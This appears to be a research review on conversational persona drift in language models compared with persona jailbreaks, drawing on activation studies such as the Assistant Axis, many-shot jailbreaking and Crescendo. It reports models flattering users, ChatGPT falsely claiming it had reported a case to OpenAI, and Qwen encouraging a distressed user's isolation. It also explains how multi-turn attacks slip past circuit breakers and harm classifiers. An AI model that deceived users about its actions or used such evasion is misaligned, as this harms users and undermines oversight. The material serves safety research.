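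In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for imitation in real ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-5.2 write new replies in 150 of these conversations and used another model to flag replies that wrongly carried something over from earlier ones, such as an invented fact or a structure the user had asked to change. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%). The researchers then retested 96 of these with the assistant's earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in every case. This is not very surprising, because a model can't repeat an invented fact that has been removed from the conversation.

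Another model had written the earlier replies in these conversations, but in one of the retests GPT-5.2 apologised for the meaningless text in "its" previous messages. Models apparently treat any text in the assistant's turns as their own. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this tendency, which would also let drift reinforce itself.

There is good evidence that models continue patterns from their own earlier turns, but much weaker evidence that this changes their character. Most of these experiments concern tasks and facts rather than character. When Liu and colleagues put reckless advice into the assistant's earlier turns, the advice rarely affected answers on other subjects.

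### Flattery as a rival explanation

A sycophantic model could produce the same transcripts without imitating its own earlier replies. Suppose it always replies with one point more enthusiasm, on some scale, than the user's latest message, and the user's next message matches the reply. After ten exchanges, the enthusiasm has risen by ten points. The model's rule never changes and depends only on the latest message, so its replies escalate only because the user's messages do.

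Something similar may happen when models talk to each other. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, at least 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then towards exchanges of symbols. One explanation cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* is that each copy responded to the other's positive tendencies with slightly stronger ones. In the debates, some models also made their partners flatter more.

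A researcher could separate the two explanations by resending a user's message from late in a conversation in a new chat. The reply should be just as effusive if the model is only pleasing the user, but calmer if the history matters. Replacing the model's earlier replies, as Li and colleagues did with tasks in 2026, would then show whether the model's own words or the user's had the effect.

*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) put models in the position of a therapy client and compared one continuous session with a series of new chats, one for each question. Grok and Gemini kept returning to training, safety testing and the prospect of being replaced, as if these were formative events in a life. These themes were 96% as common in the new chats as in the continuous session, so the questions themselves brought out nearly all of them. Accumulated conversation mainly affected the trend, as the themes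 grew more frequent over the continuous session and less frequent over the series of new chats. The difference between the trends was moderately large.

Researchers generally trace flattery to post-training, which rewards replies that people like. A flattering model may therefore still be playing the Assistant, with one of the Assistant's traits exaggerated, whereas a persona jailbreak is an attempt to make it play a different character. The tendency to please users could also contribute to jailbreaks, if it makes the model more likely to accept a role that the user requests. Flattery and jailbreaks would then share a cause that has little to do with evidence about who is speaking.

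### Records from deployed systems

The most detailed public record of a conversation going wrong comes from Allan Brooks, a Canadian who talked with ChatGPT for three weeks in May 2025. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. The transcript is more than a million words long. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained it from Brooks and published an analysis that October. He applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. Late in the conversation, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the matter to OpenAI for review, which it could not do.

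These high averages show that the model flattered Brooks, but not whether the flattery increased over the conversation. Testing that would require plotting the scores by position in the transcript, alongside the same scores for Brooks's own messages. Simple flattery would be enough to explain the record if his enthusiasm rose first and the model's followed at a constant distance, but not if the model's rose while his stayed level.

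The New York Times, which had reported the case in August, came closer to an experiment by giving the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to continue from various points. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, so the text of the conversation was evidently enough to produce this behaviour in other companies' models. Brooks had begun to break free of the belief when he described his discovery to Gemini in a new chat and got the reply that it was almost certainly false. But he also asked a different question in that chat, and in a more doubtful frame of mind, so the contrast does not show that the absence of the earlier conversation caused the different answer.

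Records also come from people for whom something has already gone wrong. All 19 users in Johnson and Huo's study had reported harm, and long conversations that end well don't get the same scrutiny. Such records can show that a failure happens and the order in which its parts appeared, but not how often long conversations fail or which feature of them is responsible. Replaying the conversations with edited histories would help identify that feature, as long as the model is still available.

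Even a perfect replay would not reveal the model's internal state. An effusive reply to Brooks could come from a model that represents a different character, from the Assistant trying to please, or from a model copying its last fifty replies. A transcript can also look unchanged after the character has gone, as with the agents that answered normally and then identified as Claude. Only OpenAI can read ChatGPT's activations, so outside researchers must reproduce such conversations with open-weight models to compare drift with a jailbreak inside the model.

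## Movement along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues recorded activations in three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) during ordinary conversations, and also in Qwen during a persona jailbreak. They reduced each reply to one number, its projection on the Assistant Axis. How much we can learn about jailbreaks and drift from that number depends on how they built the axis.

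### Building the axis

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up the list of 275 roles and to write five system prompts for each role. It also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model graded the replies. A role counted as fully played if the answering model never mentioned being an AI, and as partly played if it still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's traits.

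For each role with at least ten suitable replies, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens in those replies. They did the same for the default Assistant, which answered the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average of all the fully played roles. They computed an axis at every layer and mostly used the one from the middle of the model.

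In the two-number model from earlier, suppose the default Assistant averages (5, 4) and there are two roles, a ghost at (2, 7) and a pirate at (0, 1). The roles average (1, 4), and subtracting this from the Assistant's average gives an axis of (4, 0), which points right. The ghost and the pirate differ much more in the second number than in the first, but their second numbers average to 4, the same as the Assistant's, so the axis doesn't reflect that difference.

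Every role answered the same questions, so activations for the ghost role can't differ from the Assistant's just because the ghost was asked about different topics. That control is missing when researchers use the axis to compare a conversation about grief with one about Python.

### Why they read it as closeness to the Assistant

Subtracting one average from another always gives a direction, even if it is meaningless. The best reason to take this one seriously comes from an analysis that left out the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the role averages. The first component had characters like the bard, ghost and leviathan at one end, and the evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The three models ordered the roles along it in nearly the same way, with correlations above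 0.92.

The default Assistant, added only afterwards, fell 3% of the way in from one end of the roles' range on the first component. On the next nine components, it fell between 27% and 50% of the way in. The main way characters differ inside these models is therefore, roughly, how much they resemble the Assistant. The Assistant Axis points in a similar direction to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Steering along the axis changed how readily the models took on other roles.

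The same first component appears in Gemma before post-training (cosine 0.93). This fits the idea that post-training selects the Assistant from characters the model had already learned. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because both models processed the same replies, which the post-trained model had generated. Some of the agreement must come from that shared text.

### A jailbreak that wears off

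In the insider-trading case, Qwen's projection starts far from the Assistant end and drops further as Qwen begins to answer unethical requests. It also drops when the user asks about the broker's background, which Qwen has to make up, and rises when the user asks how a hobby trader should do research. After enough practical explanations, the projection returns to the Assistant's usual range. Qwen then refuses the next unethical question in half of the reruns, after answering all the earlier ones.

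Lu and colleagues describe this as an Assistant attractor that the model returns to when it receives familiar requests for help. Attention decay alone should weaken the broker persona whatever the user asks, but here the projection onto the Assistant Axis rose or fell depending on the question.

Qwen still complied 50% of the time after its projection had returned to normal. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the harmful questions in the researchers' dataset. The comparison is rough because the 50% figure comes from a single question, but it suggests that part of the jailbroken state persisted and that the axis didn't capture it.

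### Ordinary conversations

The ordinary conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The researchers invented five users for each domain. One of the therapy users was a graduate student with perfectionist tendencies who turned to language models late at night, when no therapist was available. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the users. Each domain had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt.

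Coding conversations and most writing conversations stayed in the Assistant's range, though Gemma drifted somewhat in writing, probably because some users wanted text in a particular voice. The projection ended up much lower in therapy and philosophy conversations, for all three models and all three simulated users. Philosophy moved Llama furthest. Coding conversations may not stay in the Assistant's range when they are much longer, since *ContextEcho* found changes in how models spoke during long coding sessions. But that benchmark scored answers and did not measure projections.

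The prompt for the simulated users complicates the comparison with jailbreaks. It told them to play a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior", so these conversations differ considerably from ones in which nobody set out to cause drift. The simulated coding users had the same instruction, so it can't by itself explain the difference between domains, but a simulated therapy client has far more opportunity to act on it.

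The published curves are also averages, which can hide sudden falls. Some conversations ended before turn 15, so part of a decline could come from a change in which conversations remained. Along the first principal component, the therapy and philosophy curves for the same conversations often fell over time, but some started low, which means the opening message caused much of the shift.

They also examined three conversations that turned harmful. In the one about Qwen's consciousness, the projection fell as the user kept pushing and then stayed low. In another, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen promised to be there forever, supported the user's plan to withdraw from other people, and missed what may have been an allusion to suicide. In the third, Llama's conversation with the distressed user, the projection declined slowly.

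The jailbreak lowered the projection at once, and the projection later recovered, while the harmful conversations lowered it slowly with no recovery. This apparent difference in mechanism may only reflect the order in which the users said things. The attacker put the whole change of character into the first message and later asked some practical questions. The distressed users became more intense as they went on and did not change the subject.

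### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moves a model along the axis, the researchers converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a message's meaning. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that guards against overfitting, to try to predict from the embedding alone both the projection of the model's next reply onto the axis and how far that projection had moved since the previous reply.

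R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change.

Replies to requests for defined tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical advice were near the Assistant end of the axis. Replies had low projections after four other kinds of message: those that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experiences, asked for writing in a specific voice, or confided something painful, such as one user's account of their hands shaking in a pottery class. Confiding something painful is the most interesting case for a theory of drift because it is the only one of the four that doesn't ask the model to speak in a way that is unusual for the Assistant.

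Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. That counts against slow accumulation. If each message moved the model slightly and these movements added up, the latest message should predict the change in position better than the position itself, which would also depend on all the earlier messages. They found that it predicts the position better. This result fits poorly with Anthropic's summary for general readers, which describes models that "steadily drift away" in therapy and philosophy conversations.

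The regression is weaker evidence than it appears, because a message also indicates what kind of conversation it belongs to. Suppose that half of all conversations are about code and stay at 0, and that in the other half each message lowers the projection by exactly 1 for 15 turns, so the movement is pure accumulation. The average position is 0 in the first group and −8 in the second, and the group alone predicts position with an R² of 0.63.

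Replies also differ for many reasons, which can be modelled as random variation of about one unit in every reply. With this variation added, the R² for the position barely changes, at 0.60. The R² for the change drops to 0.10, because each change is the difference between two noisy replies and the noise obscures the steady step of 1. Accumulation alone can therefore produce both published figures.

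The R² would also be 0.60 for the position and 0.10 for the change if the projection depended only on the latest message plus noise, and the effects of successive messages had a correlation of about 0.5. Messages within a real conversation probably are that similar, so these two values are not enough to determine whether earlier messages also affect the projection.

Earlier turns could also matter because, as Lu and colleagues note, the user's messages depend on the conversation so far. Drift could then build up over the exchange, much as flattery can escalate, even if the model responded only to the latest message. A single long jailbreak prompt has no such feedback between user and model, although an attacker who escalates slowly could exploit it.

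The regression used only message embeddings as predictors. Adding the previous projection as a second predictor would be an easy improvement. An even better test would keep the final message fixed, vary the earlier messages, and record the activations. Two studies have done something similar, but neither used the Assistant Axis.

Li and colleagues edited Qwen3-14B's earlier replies and found that the edits that changed a task's outcome also came with measurable differences in the model's later internal state, though the form of these differences varied by type of task. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that activations in two small models move steadily and almost in a straight line as an attacker adds examples before the same harmful question. So earlier text can shift a model's state even when the latest message stays the same. It is still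 not known whether an ordinary conversation shifts it along the Assistant Axis in this way.

### Does position predict harm?

A low projection isn't harmful in itself. A sea shanty written in a pirate's voice is outside the Assistant's usual range but harmless. To test whether distance from the Assistant makes harm more likely, the researchers ran two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 role prompts and one of ten innocent questions. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. All combinations come to about 1.2 million conversations per model.

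The first reply's projection onto the Assistant Axis correlated with the share of harmful answers in the second turn, with a coefficient between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model. Squaring these coefficients shows that the projection accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

Models whose first reply was near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers afterwards. Far from that end, the results depended on the role, and a model playing a demon was more likely to give harmful answers than one playing an angel at a similar distance. The researchers interpret this to mean that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not certain. That seems right, and it means that a monitor that tracks only position on this axis would flag both roles equally.

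The experiment does not establish that a model's position on the axis causes the harmful answers. The role prompt stays in the context during the second turn, so a demon prompt could lower the first projection and separately encourage a harmful second answer. The experiment also tests instructed role-play rather than unprompted drift. Letting a model drift through fifteen turns of therapy and then asking it for help with ransomware would show whether a drifted model complies with the same requests as a jailbroken one, or fails only in the way the conversation has led it to.

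*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the jailbreak fixed and varied a harmless context based on the Big Five personality traits. The attack's success rate changed with the context, as did the model's average position on a direction related to refusal. This supports the idea that a harmless context can make a model more vulnerable to attack. However, the researchers found the direction by training a classifier to separate successful attacks from failed ones, so part of the link between position and success comes from how they chose the direction.

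### Replication in 31 languages

The closest thing to a replication is by Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B from a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. For this model at least, the direction doesn't depend on the exact list of roles. They did not repeat the conversations, so the drift curves still come only from the original experiments.

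Axes built separately in 30 other languages varied in their similarity to the English axis, from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Similarity tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web. Noise explains only a little of this variation, since the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. Chinese was an exception to the trend, with a similarity of only 0.62 even though it has plenty of text on the web and the model's developer is Chinese.

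Yoo and colleagues' measurements of the default Assistant are harder to reconcile with treating the projection as a measure of character. They asked ordinary questions in each language, with no role and no attack, and projected the replies on the English axis. The English replies were above the threshold that Lu and colleagues use for activation capping. Replies in all 30 other languages were below it, and those in the languages with the least text were furthest below.

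Qwen may be less firmly in the Assistant persona in Swahili, which would help explain why jailbreaks work better in such languages. Or the projection may respond to features of the text that are unrelated to persona. It is harder to tell which because all the prompts were machine-translated and nobody checked the translations by hand. Either way, researchers need to compare a low projection with the right baseline before counting it as drift.

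The same doubt applies to subject matter. Replies about grief and Python differ in vocabulary, tone and sentence length, even when the Assistant's character is the same in both. If these differences affect the projection, therapy conversations will score lower without any change of character, and the latest message will predict the score simply because it sets the topic. Scoring sober, professional replies to distressed users would help test this. If they also scored low, part of the reported drift would be due to topic. The harmful transcripts show that real changes of character do occur, but there are only three of them, and the average curves cover hundreds of conversations.

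Other language models played the users in all the conversations behind the curves, and the researchers call for a study with people. The three tested models are fairly small by current standards, and none had training in reasoning except Qwen, whose thinking mode the researchers switched off. A model that reasons in writing before each reply produces a good deal of extra text. These experiments can't show whether that text would pull the model back towards the Assistant or sustain the drift.

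### Equal projections, different displacements

Even if a jailbroken reply and a drifted reply had exactly the same projection on the Assistant Axis, the model could be in very different states when producing them. For example, if a model's state consisted of three numbers, the first measuring closeness to the Assistant, a jailbreak might shift it by (−4, 8, 0) and a distressed conversation by (−4, 0, 8). Both shifts have a projection of −4 on the axis, but their cosine similarity is only 0.2 (their dot product, 16, divided by the product of their lengths, 80).

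Another pair with the same projection could be almost identical, such as (−4, 8, 0) and (−4, 7, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A pair could also point in largely opposite directions, such as (−4, 8, 0) and (−4, −8, 0), which have a cosine similarity of −0.6.

Real models have room for such differences. Lu and colleagues needed 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to cover 70% of the variation among roles. Qwen's third-largest component has the caregiver, the counselor and the healer at one end, and the hacker, the spy and the smuggler at the other. A devoted companion presumably belongs near the first group and an insider-trading broker near the second. The default Assistant sits between the two groups. The two failures could therefore be equally far from the Assistant on the axis but on opposite sides of it on this component. This is a guess based on the positions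 of the roles, since nobody has reported where the two conversations fall.

Some directions that matter for harm are nearly orthogonal to the Assistant Axis. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona and another for refusal in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The compliant direction had a cosine of 0.10 with the axis in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and the refusal direction had cosines of −0.12 and −0.06. A model could therefore move far towards compliance while its projection on the axis barely changed, and that small change would be towards the Assistant. This might explain why Qwen still answered half the time after it returned to the normal range, though the axis in that case came from a larger model.

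Harmful characters created by training overlap more with the axis, but not completely. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the direction that carried a fine-tuned model's misalignment had a cosine of 0.565 with the default Assistant direction, so about a third of its squared length lay along that direction. Removing only the part perpendicular to the Assistant direction still left misaligned answers at 0.0%, compared with about 28% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the model's misalignment involved more than distance from the Assistant.

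Comparing the full activation displacements from persona jailbreaks and unprompted drift would settle much of this question, but no one seems to have published such a comparison. Lu and colleagues' appendices show drift curves for every model and simulated user, both along the axis and along the first principal component. That component is so similar to the axis that it adds little independent information, and projecting onto it still gives only one number per reply.

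The comparison would need to control for topic. If a researcher subtracted the default Assistant's activations from those for a reply about share prices and those for a reply about loneliness, much of the difference between the two results would reflect the topics. It would be fairer to ask the same neutral question at the end of a jailbreak, a drifted conversation, and two controls (a harmless role-play and an equally long chat about code), then compare the activations in the answers. Lu and colleagues have released their code and the full transcripts of their case studies, so other researchers could try this on the same models.

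## Other changes inside the model

The Assistant Axis measures closeness to a single character. Researchers have also tracked directions for factual answers, harmful text and particular character traits. No published study seems to have measured both persona jailbreaks and unprompted drift along any of these directions, so comparing them requires combining results from different experiments.

### A direction for factual answers

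For *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of yes-or-no questions in which "yes" was the factual answer to half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. This showed how the model represented both the right and wrong answers, regardless of which it would have chosen.

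They then fitted a logistic regression to the answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The regression finds the direction that best separates two groups, and this direction gives every answer a score. The margin for a set of questions is the total score of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. If the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it adds −2, because the wrong answer now lies further towards the "factual" end.

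Their first version of the direction was unreliable. When they told the model that it was opposite day and added two examples of reversed answers, the margin for unrelated science questions became negative. A direction for ethics also flipped. The first version had probably reflected which answer the Assistant was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore refitted it with opposite-day prompts in the training data, so that it had to label answers correctly even when the model was reversing them.

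### The topic inverts while general facts hold

They used the new direction on two conversations replayed to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. One was a published conversation about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. They included the second because its questions have less disputable answers. The model's accuracy changed as follows:

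| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The activations changed in the same way. The margin for general facts stayed roughly level, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. This happened at almost every layer where the researchers could find a reliable direction, starting about a third of the way through the model.

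The opposite-day instruction ruined the model's answers on every topic, while the conversations mostly affected answers on their own topics. The exception was questions about the model's identity, where accuracy fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which it had called itself a god. One would expect this if the model had taken on a character, since a character who claims to be a god has a reason to deny being a language model but no reason to be wrong about whether sound travels in a vacuum.

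Comparing opposite day with the two conversations doesn't establish that attacks have broader effects than drift. The opposite-day instruction reversed every answer by design, which most persona jailbreaks don't do. Lampinen and colleagues also describe both conversations as involving role-play or jailbreaking, so neither is a clear case of unprompted drift.

### A role or just a topic?

Three further experiments make the simplest explanation unlikely: that a long text about consciousness changes how a model represents consciousness, whoever is speaking.

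In the first, the model's context contained a story that a user had asked for. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect on the margin for related questions. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the tested model, had more effect, but much less than the conversations did. If exposure to the topic were enough, the stories should have had about as much effect as the conversations.

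The second experiment compared a replayed conversation with a live one. The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies, adjusting the user's messages slightly to fit them. The margin inverted much as it had in the replay. Prewritten text in the Assistant's turns can therefore change the model's state about as much as text the model has generated. This makes a shared mechanism more plausible, because many-shot jailbreaking relies on invented replies, while drift occurs in conversations where the model writes its own. However, the researchers tested only one conversation this way.

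In the third, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin began to swing back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing. Every message added more text about consciousness, so exposure to that text alone should have produced a steady trend or a plateau.

The swings may also occur because the model simply follows the most recent message. The story experiment avoids this problem, but a story differs from a conversation in more than its lack of an assigned role. For example, it makes no first-person claims on behalf of the model that answers the questions. Liu and colleagues' experiments on reckless advice strengthen the case for a role. The advice stayed the same, but it affected Gemini's other answers only when the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue.

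Liu and colleagues also looked for a matching change inside gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They computed a direction for the extra effect of asking the model to continue harmful advice, compared with asking it to continue safe advice. This direction was almost perpendicular to the one for harmful content (cosine about 0.02), as expected if reading bad advice and adopting it are different states. But the evidence is weak. With harmful advice, adding the request to continue lowered the average projection slightly, from 235.8 to 232.4, so the measured effect of 24.7 seems to come mostly from a larger fall with safe advice. Steering along the direction also didn't change the model's behaviour any more clearly than steering along control directions did.

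*Many Are My Names* (2026) complicates the contrast between stories and roles. It breaks a model's activations into many separate features and finds some that move the model between the Assistant and role-played characters. Its results suggest that the model partly uses the same machinery to distinguish the Assistant from a story. If so, it is surprising that stories had so little effect on factual answers. The reason may be that Lampinen and colleagues asked their questions after the story had ended. By then the model had presumably gone back to answering as the Assistant, whereas a persona jailbreak or an intimate conversation has no such ending.

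### Recovery, size and reversed steering

Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role play, and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge or beliefs change. To test how easily the change could be undone, they added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user revealed that the model was being evaluated and asked it to review its replies. The model criticised them. The margin for chakra questions then moved a long way back towards the right answers but remained below zero. Part of the earlier state evidently persisted after the change of role, much as Qwen sometimes kept answering unethical questions after its projection on the Assistant Axis had recovered. The margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank after the criticism, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

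Model size also mattered. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed in a similar way to the 27-billion one, but somewhat less, while the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context, but following a conversation closely may be what leads a model out of character. Larger Claude 2.0 models also picked up harmful behaviour from fewer examples. The researchers reproduced the opposite-day result on Qwen3 14B, but could not test the consciousness conversation because the model answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly to begin with.

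Their steering experiment complicates any comparison of attacks and drift, because steering along the same direction can have opposite effects depending on the earlier conversation. They found another direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the model would say "yes". With no earlier conversation, steering along it made "yes" more likely, as intended. At the end of the chakras conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely on the chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, it had a similar effect with and without the conversation.

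A direction's effect can therefore change partway through a conversation, and a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee that the direction will work in another. The same projection on a direction might also affect the behaviour of a jailbroken model and a drifted model differently. The experiment does not show that the "factuality" direction controls the answers, because the researchers steered along a different direction at a different position in the text.

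### An attack that looks harmless

An attacker can sometimes jailbreak a model without giving it another character. In Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, the user starts with innocuous questions and refers back to the model's own replies until the model writes something it would have refused if asked directly. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines Crescendo's effect on the standard Llama 3 8B chat model and on a version with extra training, called circuit breakers, that disrupts the model's activations when it begins to produce harmful text. In earlier work, this training had lowered the success rate of various single-prompt attacks to an average of 3.8%. Crescendo still succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts on the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% on the standard model.

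The researchers trained a classifier for each version to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the activations at each token. The training data came from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. On tokens left out of training, the classifiers were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate. These figures may overstate how accurate the classifiers would be on new replies, because the researchers split the tokens at random, so tokens from the same reply could be in both the training and test sets.

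They then applied the classifiers to the final, harmful reply in five successful attacks, keeping the reply the same but varying how much of the earlier conversation the model saw. As they included more turns, the classifiers generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The biggest drop usually came with the first turn added, though one of the five attacks didn't follow this pattern. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the harmful content, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose considerably. Since the reply was identical each time, the context must have changed how the model represented it.

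Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no message contains anything explicitly harmful, so the activations stay in a region associated with harmless text and the model continues to comply. Many drifting conversations would probably look similar, since a user who confides in a chatbot isn't requesting anything harmful. A safeguard that reacts to harmful requests would not be triggered. A direct persona jailbreak is more conspicuous because it asks for a disreputable character at the start. In the insider-trading case, Qwen was already far from the Assistant end of the axis in its first reply.

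However, Crescendo and drift may be alike only in this respect. The classifiers were trained to separate harmful text from harmless text, not to detect changes of character. During Crescendo, the model might still be the helpful Assistant, answering what looks like a reasonable follow-up question, whereas in drift the character changes. The classifiers could classify both as equally harmless even if the two produce very different displacements. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested neither drifted conversations nor persona jailbreaks.

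Another of their results is hard to explain by roles. When they put the whole earlier conversation into a single user message, so that the model's replies no longer appeared in the Assistant's turns, the share of tokens labelled harmful hardly changed. Preventing the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies raised that share in some attacks but had much less effect in others. Perhaps content determines whether a reply is labelled harmful, while an assigned role determines what the model says about itself. If so, Crescendo and a conversation about consciousness would depend on different parts of the context.

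The study covers only five conversations, one type of attack and two closely related models. The researchers also acknowledge that the classifiers may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness between the training exchanges and the attacks.

### Does "harmless" mean harmless?

Openly harmful prompts can also end up in the "harmless" region. In the many-shot experiment from *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, the activations for a harmful question moved steadily from the harmful region to the "harmless" one as the number of examples before it rose from 1 to 16. The examples contained plenty of explicit harm, so a lack of explicit harm can't explain the shift. The "harmless" region may partly represent requests the model is about to answer, which are nearly always harmless in ordinary use.

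The paper explains the movement by proposing that, to a first approximation, each harmful example in a prompt changes the activations as a small training step on that example would. That would make a jailbreak a kind of temporary fine-tuning, and the same reasoning would apply to an ordinary conversation. But the paper's formula averages the effects of the examples, so sixteen examples with similar effects should move the activations about as far as one. The formula therefore does not explain the steady movement that the researchers observed.

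The direction of movement also depends on where researchers measure it. In *TrajGuard* (2026), jailbreaks on three models often started in the harmless region at the end of the prompt and moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote its reply. Crescendo replies were mostly still on the harmless side. The two studies used different attacks and scores, so they don't directly contradict each other. Their results still make it risky to compare an attack measured at the prompt with drift measured over a reply.

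### Attacks compared with harmless conversations

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Husieva and Alvarez ran three automated multi-turn attacks, Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they generated harmless conversations on matching topics. They also put the harmful and harmless requests after neutral filler turns, to separate the effect of an attack's length from that of its content.

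They computed directions from harmless conversations to harmful ones and tested how well these separated the two at the end of the user's message. They measured separation as the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Separation was weak in early turns and stronger in later ones, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was best when the model was given the full conversation. Removing the earlier turns or putting everything into one message generally made it worse.

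This result and Bullwinkel and colleagues' can both be true, although they look like opposites. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the first separates harmful single prompts from harmless ones. A late turn in an attack might have the activation (0, 5) and a late turn in a harmless conversation (0, 0). A classifier that had learned only the first number would not distinguish these turns, but a direction computed from whole conversations would. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by hiding harmfulness from the model. They also suggest a more mundane reason for the better separation, that the attacker's later messages state the harmful aim more openly.

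The attacks also differed from each other. The directions for Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most alike, while X-Teaming's was closer to perpendicular to both. A direction computed from one attack worked moderately well on the others, but usually less well than on the attack it came from. Any comparison with drift would therefore have to name the attack, because drift might match the displacement for one attack and not another.

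The study's harmless conversations had fixed goals and were not meant to make the model leave its character, so the study shows how attacks differ from conversations that go well. Adding conversations in which the model drifts from its persona without an attacker would allow a comparison of the two failures. For the attacks, researchers could use the 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks described in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), which may be closer to real conversations than attacks generated by another model.

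### Directions for character traits

Harmfulness and factuality are weak evidence of which character is speaking. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, introduced an automated way to find a direction for a trait from a description of that trait. They applied it to three traits: evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applied a similar procedure to a small Llama model. For empathy, one system prompt asked the model to respond with compassion, and another asked it to stay detached and stick to the facts. The researchers discarded replies that did not show the requested behaviour, then subtracted one prompt's average activations from the other's.

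Chen and colleagues found that system prompts encouraging a trait raised the projection on that trait's direction before the model began its reply. Adding examples of the trait to the prompt did the same. Replies tended to show the trait more strongly when the projection was higher. Instructions and examples can thus move a model along the same direction, as the Bayesian account would predict. But the relationship between the projection and the trait was weaker among prompts of the same type, so the method is better at detecting an outright instruction to be evil than the slight changes of tone with which unprompted drift often begins.

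Examples in the context can also establish a character without describing it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses such examples to obtain trait directions, having models continue everyday dialogues and stories in character. A drifting conversation could supply similar examples, although the study's examples were chosen to show one trait clearly.

Trait directions could reveal differences that the Assistant Axis misses. A conversation with a distressed user might raise projections onto the empathy and sycophancy directions, while a jailbreak that asks for a criminal character might raise the projection onto the "evil" direction. Su and colleagues found a higher "evil" projection in successful jailbreaks, but only in a model they had trained to have a malicious character.

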